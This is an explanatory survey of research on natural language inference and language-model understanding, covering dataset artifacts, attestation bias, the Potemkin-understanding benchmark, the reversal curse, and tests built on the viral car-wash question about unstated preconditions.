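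Embeddings made contradictions harder to detect. Mexico and Peru have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, although someone who is in Mexico is not in Peru. DIRT confused phrases of opposite meaning for the same reason. Decomposable Attention's accuracy on contradictions fell from 46% to 20% as the embeddings of the two words became more similar.

KIM did poorly on the planets for a different reason. The lookup rule got all 60 of these pairs right, so WordNet had the necessary information, but KIM got only three right. It had to learn how to use WordNet's relations by training on SNLI, where it got little practice with planets. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which KIM missed the contradiction between "South Korean" and "North Korean" although WordNet relates "north" to "south". They found that KIM's attention to those two words was too low.

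WordNet did not make KIM reliable in general, either. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) trained networks on one entailment dataset and evaluated them on another, and KIM failed along with the rest.

### Labels that the hypothesis gives away

The networks could score well on SNLI without much word knowledge partly because H alone often reveals the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the test right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network and got 69.0%. On MNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, both groups' classifiers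 scored about 55%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

In Poliak and colleagues' counts, the word "sleeping" occurs in 108 hypotheses, 88% of which are contradictions. A worker who has to write something false about a photo of people playing football can write that they are sleeping, and the same is true for almost any photo of people doing something. A classifier that learns to answer "contradiction" when it sees "sleeping" has learned this habit of the workers and doesn't need to know anything about sleep or football.

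Researchers call such regularities annotation artifacts. Some workers created another by deleting words from T to write entailed hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses contain only words from T, compared with 0.2% of the others. Such hypotheses probably taught ESIM to accept sentences that closely resemble T, as it did on the one-word test.

Even if the label can be guessed from H alone, a network that also sees T may not be guessing. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test into the pairs that their classifier got right and those it got wrong. ESIM scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second. The lower figure is still far above chance, so ESIM did compare the two passages, but its overall score overstated how well it did so. The division is imperfect because some of the easy pairs involve genuine inferences. For example, "animal"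 is a telltale word for entailment, but it also follows from "dog" by definition.

Poliak and colleagues tested a classifier that was given only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one of these six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that was also given T scored 80.6%. The hypotheses in that dataset include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge without reading T. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias, because the classifier is using facts about the world.

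### Pretrained models on the same test

The one-word test soon stopped being difficult. In late 2018 Google released BERT, a network that learns from a lot of ordinary text before it trains on entailment pairs. BERT scored 92.2% or 94.2%, depending on its size, in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019), and 95.8% in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019). The last score is above the human estimate, and BERT reached it without WordNet.

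In Li and colleagues' experiments, BERT recognized 93% of the contradictions. OpenAI's first GPT model was also pretrained but recognized 73%, fewer than KIM, so pretraining alone did not guarantee high accuracy.

BERT had also learned which of two words is more general. Li and colleagues found 32 pairs in the test in which T entails H but H does not entail T, and swapped T and H in each. A network that has learned this distinction should accept the original and reject the swapped version. BERT's rate of "entailment" answers fell by 97 percentage points after the swap, compared with 25 for ESIM.

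Text and WordNet supplied partly different knowledge. BERT detected the contradiction between a sunlit neighborhood and a moonlit one, which WordNet did not cover, while KIM detected one between "inside" and "outside" that BERT missed. On a separate test of antonyms, BERT got 56% right and KIM 49%, but at least one of them was right on 65% of the examples.

Supplying word relations seems to help later language models much less. In *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2026) gave small models relations from ConceptNet, a public network of simple facts such as that a dog is a type of mammal. On 1,104 varied pairs, adding the direct relations between the words of T and H changed Llama 3.2's score from 60.0% to 59.8% and Phi-3 Medium's from 76.8% to 77.3%. A more elaborate method, which queried each model four times with different groups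 of relations and used a trained decision tree to choose the final answer, gained 3.5 and 1.1 points, respectively. Because the tree was trained on labeled pairs, some of the gain may not come from the relations.

### Entailment scores in 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models in November 2026, but not the strongest models of that date. The table gives the results for six of the eight. RTE here is a set assembled from the early RTE tasks, and ANLI is a dataset for which people were asked to write hypotheses meant to fool strong models. The last column is for 148 new pairs, described below.

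| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% | 97.3% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | 96.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% | 93.9% |

Of these six models, only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, and it did worst on MNLI and best on the harder ANLI. MNLI's labels may be part of the reason. *Lost in Inference* examines 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B was marked wrong on and finds that all of them left some room for interpretation. For one pair, 31 of 100 people gave the same answer as the model.

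The old giveaways are still in the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the strongest signs of contradiction for a classifier that sees only SNLI's hypotheses. To find out how much such cues help current models, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from the pairs and measured how much of each model's advantage over chance survived:

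share kept = (score without nouns − chance) / (score with nouns − chance)

The seven models that answered directly kept 36–70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its advantage on MNLI, scoring roughly 72% on sentences with no nouns. A person could not judge many of these sentences.

The models might have memorized MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also made new pairs that the models could not have seen, using Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the imitations than on the pairs without cues. When they instead removed small words, including "not" and "never", the models they tested did better on the pairs without cues. The cues therefore explain the pattern better than memorization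 does.

With the sentences intact, the models got 93–98% of the pairs without cues right, so they can draw such inferences when the wording of H gives no obvious help. These pairs were easy, though, because the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label. Other language models wrote the hypotheses and may have left subtler cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found that a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses, without the texts, did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models share writing habits.

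### Accepting a hypothesis because it is true

A language model can also ignore T and judge H by recalling whether H is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023). They used short pairs in which T and H name the same two things. They first asked each model whether H was true, false or unknown, then replaced the verb phrase in T with a random one so that T would no longer support H. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

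GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the altered pairs whose H it labeled true and 18.8% of the rest, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. About one in ten altered pairs happened to be a real entailment, which explains some of these answers but probably not the difference between the two groups.

McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias because the models favor hypotheses that their training text probably stated. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped. The two rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%, but their ratio stayed the same.

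This error comes from the model's knowledge of the world. Suppose T is "Google owns YouTube" and H is "Google bought YouTube". H is true, but it does not follow from T, because a company can own something it built itself. A model without knowledge of the purchase would have to compare "owns" with "bought", but one trained on that fact can skip the comparison and answer "entailment". The RTE guidelines ruled out this shortcut by telling annotators never to judge H by common knowledge alone. Teaching the model more facts about companies would give it more opportunities to make the mistake.

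The models did very badly on pairs like this one, where the truth of H points to the wrong label. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 10.8 on these pairs, compared with 85.0 on pairs where the truth of H points to the right label. McKenna and colleagues then replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X", so that the models could no longer recognize the facts. Scores on the difficult pairs rose from 10.8 to 18.8 for GPT-3.5, from 8.1 to 34.4 for LLaMA and from 31.5 to 46.6 for PaLM. All three models got worse on the other pairs, where memorized facts had been helping. The truth of H made less difference on RTE-1, where PaLM scored 87.1 on pairs where it pointed to the right label and 83.4 on the others.

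GPT-4 showed the same tendency in a smaller experiment. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this bias from the one that Poliak and colleagues found, in which a classifier learns telltale words from the entailment dataset. Cleaning up that dataset would not remove the facts that a language model has already learned from general text.

Newer models can answer without the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the evidence from 1,519 yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence with each question. The six models they tested kept 64–89% of their advantage over chance. This is useful to someone who only wants the answer, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know whether a particular document supports the answer, such as an employee asking about the company's own rules.

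The BioASQ result confirms that the models have the knowledge that attestation bias requires, but it doesn't show that they still misuse it, because without evidence they could only answer from what they already knew. Scores of 93–98% on the new Wikipedia pairs suggest that current models usually do follow T, at least when H is not a familiar fact. Measuring the bias would require testing the models on true hypotheses that T does not support, as McKenna and colleagues did.

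### Are altered tests fair?

Critics often object that altered tests are unnatural or merely different from the training data, so a low score is little evidence of what a model knows. *MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) cites a 2021 paper by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl that makes this case.

The networks' low scores on Glockner and colleagues' test may partly reflect how it differs from SNLI. SNLI has roughly equal numbers of each label, while the test consists mostly of contradictions, and networks trained on SNLI had learned that near-identical sentences are usually entailments. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports that after a little training on sentences that differ by one word, all the networks it examined learned to solve a test of this kind, although only BERT also kept its high score on SNLI.

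But the unfamiliar format cannot explain all of the failures on the one-word test. KIM and BERT had trained on the same SNLI pairs as ESIM, and the test was just as unfamiliar to them, yet they did far better. KIM had additional word knowledge from WordNet, and BERT had it from ordinary text.

McKenna and colleagues' main comparison also remains valid, because they altered T in the same way whether or not the model considered H true. The objection applies more strongly to their experiments with substituted names, which produced sentences like "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith". GPT-3.5 recognized 92% of the entailments with the original names but only 55% with common substitutes. Some of that drop may have occurred because the sentences were strange.

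Zgreabăn and colleagues tried to answer the objection by changing the test sentences as little as possible. They picked a word that appears in both T and H and replaced it in both with the same new word, keeping only replacements to which a language model assigned at least as high a probability in that position as the original. For instance, "A girl in a red coat is singing" entails "A girl is singing", and the inference still holds when "woman" replaces "girl" in both sentences. The grammar, the overlap between the sentences and even the telltale words mostly stay the same.

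The models scored about as well on individual variants as on the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues then counted an original pair as solved only if the model got a certain share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy when the required share was about half, and fell below it when the share was 60% or more. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that the models generalize poorly, which seems too strong, because when a model got the original pair right, it also got 97% of the variants right on average. The two language models in the study, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, were also small and from 2024. Still, swapping one ordinary word for another sometimes changed a model's answer, even though the inference was the same.

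## Stating a definition and failing to apply it

In 2009, WordNet contained the definition of "newsagent", but Boeing's program apparently did not use it. A language model can usually state such a definition when asked. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could also apply the definitions they stated. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

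Their opening example is GPT-4o's handling of the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when it had to write in it, it produced words that did not rhyme. It then recognized that they did not. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which interprets the example differently, gives the words as "out" and "soft".

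Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write faulty haikus, so one good question exposes the mistake. They call a set of questions S a keystone if nobody who misunderstands the concept could get all of them right. If f is a person's way of judging examples and f* is the correct way, then for a keystone:

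f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

The benchmark uses a correct definition as the keystone. If a model can define a concept correctly and still misjudge examples of it, the exam does not test the model's understanding.

### The benchmark

The 32 concepts include 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory, such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

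- **Classification:** deciding whether an example is an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- **Generation:** writing an instance that meets extra constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

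The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, the researchers doubled this share, because a model that guesses gets half the answers right. Suppose that a model defines slant rhyme correctly and then misjudges three of ten word pairs:

potemkin rate = 2 × 3/10 = 0.6

A rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing. The overall rate for classification was 0.55, so 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The table gives the share of wrong answers for all three tasks, without the doubling.

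| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Classification is the task most like textual entailment, because the model reads about a case and decides whether a term applies to it. Results varied greatly by subject. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that reasons at length before answering, misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but 41% of those about psychological biases. A model can calculate whether a strategy is dominant, but it needs judgment to decide whether a Reddit post about a secretive girlfriend shows "naive cynicism". The correct label for the bias examples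 was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

Game theory was the hardest subject in generation. Averaged over the seven models, about 70% of the game theory answers were wrong, compared with 16% of those on biases. The extra constraints probably explain part of this, since a valid zero-sum game fails if it repeats a number when the prompt required every number to be different. For symmetric games, the constraint that no number may appear twice, even across players, seems impossible to meet, because both players receive the same payoff when they make the same choice. The 40% error rate for generation therefore overstates how often the models failed to apply a definition.

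### Models that contradict themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or no consistent idea. They asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so in 1.5%.

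Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself in fewer than 5% of cases but still failed 41% of the generation questions. It may have represented some concepts consistently but wrongly, or it may have represented them correctly and missed the constraints.

In another experiment, after a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded both its answers and versions of them with a deliberate error. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The paper doubles this to 0.62 and reports it as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. In one example, Claude answered that two people are third cousins if one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. Claude had applied the concept correctly, but it then marked the answer wrong.

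### Objections

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students can memorize a definition and still be unable to use it, so a correct definition may not guarantee understanding even in humans. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, but without a human score we can't tell how much of the gap is specific to language models.

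Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a simulation, they required a model to classify some examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this made its later answers only modestly more reliable. But their measure of success was strict. The model had to get ten further questions right, and a model that is right 90% of the time would do that only about 35% of the time.

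The post also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse than they are. That is fair for classification, but the post also halves the figures for generation and editing, which the paper had not doubled. The post's figure of 20% for those two tasks should be 40%.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* accepts the rhyme example but doubts that it shows an illusion of understanding. The abilities to explain a task, perform it and spot errors in it usually go together in people, but the paper suggests that a language model may have all three without connecting them well. It adds that one cannot tell from the model's behavior whether the mechanism for rhyming was missing, unused, misapplied or overridden. GPT-4o did recognize that its two words did not rhyme, so ignorance of how they sound cannot explain the error.

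### Related tests in 2026

Mancoridis and colleagues do not appear to have replied to these objections, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of their benchmark on the models of 2026. In the closest newer test, reported in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words. They then asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and three other models whether each definition was correct.

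All five models were much better at spotting faulty definitions than at accepting genuine ones. The researchers had expected them to recognize the genuine definitions and miss subtle faults. Most of the models tended to look for reasons to reject a definition, or even invent them. Opus 4.6 was more lenient and often accepted a definition after identifying a problem with it, which resembles GPT-4o's failure to act on what it knew about rhyme.

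Some faults were easy to notice without technical knowledge. For example, one altered definition describes a hyperparameter as a "variable used to define the structure and how it is trained", where "it" doesn't refer to anything sensible. The prompt also did not mention the standard, so a model might reject a genuine definition because other glossaries word it differently. The results show that the models were unreliable judges of definitions, but they don't show how well the models apply the definitions they accept.

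A gap between stating and applying knowledge also appears in tests of reasoning about other people's minds. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about what people know or believe with questions that require using that knowledge. The gap was large on one benchmark, at most 8.5 percentage points on another, and reversed for a Qwen model on a third. Prompting or further training recovered part of the lost accuracy. The gap therefore depends heavily on the task and the model, so the rates from Mancoridis and colleagues' 32 concepts may not apply to a word like "newsagent".

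### From a description back to the word

The newsagent pair requires a step from a word to its definition, but other pairs require a step from a definition to the word. If T is that a man sold newspapers in his own shop and H is that he was a newsagent, the reader has to find the word that fits the description.

Newsagents sell newspapers, but so do street vendors and supermarkets, so a newspaper seller is not necessarily a newsagent. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the general point that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". A fair test of whether a model can reverse a statement therefore has to use descriptions that fit only one answer.

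In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used such descriptions for invented people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings, and then asked about the facts in both orders. In a separate test, they put the fact in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The table shows the results for the largest GPT-3 model.

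| Order of the fact | Trained, same order | Trained, reverse order | In the prompt, reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

After training on sentences that put the name first, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Yet it could reverse the same kind of fact perfectly when the fact was in the prompt, so it was capable of the inference. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adjusts the network to predict B after A, and that this adjustment does not help it predict A after B.

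They also tested GPT-4 on questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker than the experiment with invented people, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 might also have been trained not to reveal personal information, although older Llama models without such training showed the same pattern.

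### Facts learned in training and facts in the prompt

Judging an entailment pair requires knowledge from both the prompt and training. T is in the prompt, so a model should have little trouble reversing the statement that Tomlinson worked as a newsagent. The model learned the definition of "newsagent" in training and may recall it more easily in one direction than in the other.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) confirms that models reverse facts better when the facts are in the prompt than when they are learned through further training. It also found that training alone had some success when the fact belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, perhaps because other facts supported the reversed conclusion. The same effect should help with ordinary words, which occur in many connected statements. Very small models can fail even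 when the fact is in the prompt. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025), models about the size of GPT-2 (2019) had trouble reversing a father–son relation this way.

More text does not remove the problem entirely. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things come up very often and most come up rarely. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order on the whole internet. They trained a model on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

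Even with this improvement, a model may still store the two directions of a fact separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods and found that reversal worked only if training had made the model predict the item it later had to supply. Their measurements of the networks suggest that the two directions remain separate entries. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) proposes, as a related cause, that a network represents the same concept inconsistently and mixes it up with others.

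Calderon and colleagues still found the effect in the leading models they tested in their 2026 study of recall. These models handled reversed questions well when they could choose from several answers, but struggled when they had to produce the answer without reasoning first. They had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but had more difficulty recalling them.

### Ordinary words and rare ones

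*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions with dictionary words. Six open models from 2024 were given definitions of 1,503 English nouns, paraphrased from WordNet's glosses, and each model had 21 tries to name each word. Depending on the model, all 21 tries failed for 15–29% of the words.

One definition described the belief that a country should manage its international relations without consulting others. The largest Qwen model answered "isolationism" every time, although it could pick the right word, "unilateralism", from four options. When the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 further attempts.

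The models could usually define words that they recognized but could not name. Researchers graded the definitions from four models, and 73–81% were correct for these words, compared with about 92% for words the models could name.

These failure rates do not apply to everyday vocabulary. In a pilot, models named about 90% of the words in the more frequent group, so Xia and colleagues chose two thirds of the final set from words too rare to appear in a large collection of film subtitles. Some definitions were also ambiguous. Three people checked the definitions of 640 words that at least one model had failed to name, and at least two of them agreed that the definition identified a single word in only 330 cases.

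The first letter helped just as much with those 330 words as with the rest. Over all the English failures, models given the first letter found the right word in 61.6% of cases, compared with 11.2% when they simply tried again. For invented people, by contrast, the description gave the correct name no advantage. But the models may have gone through words beginning with that letter and checked which one fitted, instead of recalling the word directly from the description. That would require only knowing what each word means, and Xia and colleagues could not rule it out.

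Asking a model to reason step by step also raised its success on the missing English words, by 31 points over retrying with the same number of attempts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Llama 3 70B named the word for 79.5% of descriptions after seeing one worked example and 89.5% after seeing 24. The examples were about other words, so they did not supply the missing definitions. Some failures to name a word must therefore come from how the question is asked.

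So common words cause much less trouble than rare words or obscure facts. The studies do not measure how often the best models of late 2026 fail on dictionary words, but in Xia and colleagues' experiment, larger models failed less often than smaller ones in the same family.

### Sell and seller

Inferring "seller of newspapers" from "sells newspapers" requires knowing how "sells" and "seller" are related. Xia and colleagues' test provides little evidence about this inference because they removed words that resemble a word in their own definition, as "abstention" resembles "abstaining". This filter would exclude "seller" if its definition contained "sells", and perhaps "newsagent" too, because it begins like "newspapers".

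*Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examines how language models turn adjectives into nouns. English does this with different endings, as in "happiness" and "sanity". A model could follow rules about which ending goes with which kind of adjective, or it could choose by analogy with similar words it has seen. To test this, the researchers fitted a rule-based model and an analogy-based model to the language model's training text and checked how well each predicted the language model's choices. They conclude that analogy plays a larger part than people had thought.

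The choice between "-ness" and "-ity" is mainly about form, since both endings usually turn an adjective into the name of a quality. A model could choose the usual ending every time without knowing who does what in a sale. The labels added to WordNet's noun–verb links recorded who does what.

Familiar words are a poor test of whether a model has learned the "-er" and "-ee" pattern, because it may have learned "seller" as a separate word. An invented verb avoids this problem. Given the sentence "Ana plonded Ben," a model should identify Ana as the plonder and Ben as the plondee. A model that can only produce the two nouns has learned how English forms such words, but it must also assign them to the right people to show that it has learned what the endings mean.

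Neither Mancoridis and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report results for occupations, so their error rates cannot be applied directly to "newsagent" or "seller". A test for occupations would ask a model to define each one, judge whether a person in a short text has that occupation, and name it from a description. Using the same words in all three tasks would show whether a model lacked the definition or had it and failed to apply it.

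## The car wash question and other unstated preconditions

In February 2026, Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to Kévin's Mastodon post, which drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News.

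The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The question is difficult because the reader has to supply this unstated precondition and let it override the most conspicuous fact in the question, the 50-meter distance, which for most errands is a good reason to walk. Unlike the newsagent pair, the question contains no word that a model might be unable to define.

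### Opper's test of models and people

Opper, a company that sells access to language models, put the car wash question to 53 of them, asking each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single attempt, 11 models chose "drive". Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five chose "drive" every time, 15 chose it sometimes, and 33 never did.

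The share of right answers hardly changed between the two rounds, from 21% on the single attempt to 20% over the 530 repeats. Wunderlich writes that the results got worse in the second round, but that round used a stricter standard, ten right answers out of ten, which exposed some lucky successes. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It repeated this argument on all ten later attempts but chose "walk" each time.

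Opper also had the survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Tang (2026) states in *BrainBench* that every human immediately recognizes the answer to a similar question about returning a rental car across the street, but admits to having no formal human baseline. Rapidata's figure contradicts the claim that such questions are effortless for everyone, at least when people only have to press one of two buttons. Some of those who chose "walk" may not have read the question carefully, and the survey cannot separate them from people who thought about it.

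People nevertheless did much better than the models when each person and each model answered once. Wunderlich also compares the share of people who chose "drive" with GPT-5's seven right answers out of ten, but the second figure measures how often one model was right over repeated attempts. Many of the people who chose "drive" might do so every time, whereas GPT-5 changed its answer from one attempt to the next.

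### Is the question ambiguous?

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that some people blamed the question for being unclear. The question omits the car's location, and a person who wants to wash a car would hardly ask whether to leave it behind, so a cooperative listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash. Opper's forced choice made the test more artificial by preventing the models from asking for clarification.

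These objections explain few of the recorded errors. The models that chose "walk" cited saving fuel and helping the environment, not the possibility that the car was already there. The four assistants in the original post could have asked where the car was, but they recommended walking. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, doubts that an assistant should ask why the user is going to the car wash, because "that would get annoying really quickly".

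Ambiguity is still a problem for anyone who designs such tests. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked trained raters to judge 141 everyday scenarios with unstated preconditions, and kept 100 on which at least four of five agreed. One of the rejected scenarios has the same identifier that the paper uses elsewhere for its car wash question. The only recorded reason is that the scenario failed a second round of rating after a rewrite, and the problem may have been in a companion version without the precondition. Even so, a set of questions that people have checked is better evidence than one viral question.

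### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues first measured how distance and the precondition each affected the answers of seven open models. They calculated how probable "walk" and "drive" were as answers at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and combined the two in a score:

score = log(probability of "walk") − log(probability of "drive")

A positive score favors walking. The score was also measured for a trip to a coffee shop, which does not require a car. If the need for a car determined the answer, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, in all seven models, it fell gradually as the distance grew, much as the coffee shop score did. The precondition only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount.

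Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for a coffee shop 10 meters away and 4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. Even at 4.9, "walk" was still about 130 times as probable as "drive". The model switched to driving at 2 kilometers for the car wash and at 5 kilometers for the coffee shop.

Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, mostly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. That preference was only 0.9 at 10 meters even for coffee, so a modest reduction was enough to reverse it. But in Opper's test, where the model had to write out a reason, it chose "drive" only once in ten attempts.

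### Removing the precondition

A model may answer "drive" because driving is usually the safe choice in such questions, whether or not the car is needed. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues paired each of their 100 scenarios with a version in which a small edit removes the precondition. In one pair, they changed a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. They then calculated each model's selectivity, where the cautious answer is the one that respects the precondition:

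selectivity = share of cautious answers with the precondition − share without it

A model that always gives the cautious answer has a selectivity of 0, and one that gives it only when necessary has a selectivity of 1. GPT-5.4 gave the cautious answer in 92% of cases with the precondition and 31% of cases without it, so its selectivity was 0.61.

The table shows results from July 2026 for six of the ten models. The last column covers the 16 scenarios of the car wash type, in which something has to be at the destination.

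| Model | Cautious answer, precondition present | Cautious answer, precondition removed | Cautious answer, car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | – |

The best models had stopped missing preconditions of the car wash type, but others still often missed them. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the ten models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average. They did far better on other kinds of preconditions, such as whether a shop offers the service or whether the tools can do the job.

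All ten models also made the opposite mistake and applied preconditions that were no longer there. A test containing only questions like the original would not reveal this, and would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first. Its selectivity of 0.82 ranks it fourth. The raters' own selectivity was 0.87, which only DeepSeek V4 Pro exceeded, and only slightly. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios stayed in the test.

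Automatic grading can hide these errors or report errors that didn't occur. Li, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to scenarios, including versions from which they had removed the key precondition. When they told GPT-5.4 which precondition the scenario was about, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. Without that information, it graded every answer correctly.

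### New wordings and newer models

Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says in the company's article that models no longer get the viral question wrong because "it's been learned". New wordings are therefore a better test. In March 2026, Tang gave eight Claude and GPT models five questions of this type, including the one about the rental car and one about whether to walk or sail to a dock for a boat repair. On average, the models got 40% right, and GPT-4o got none.

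Models also answer more accurately when the question hints less strongly at the wrong answer. In an earlier and larger set of prompts, Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios with three strengths of cue, such as a car wash that is 50 meters away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Across 14 models, accuracy was 70% with the strongest cue, 76% with the middle one and 84% with the weakest.

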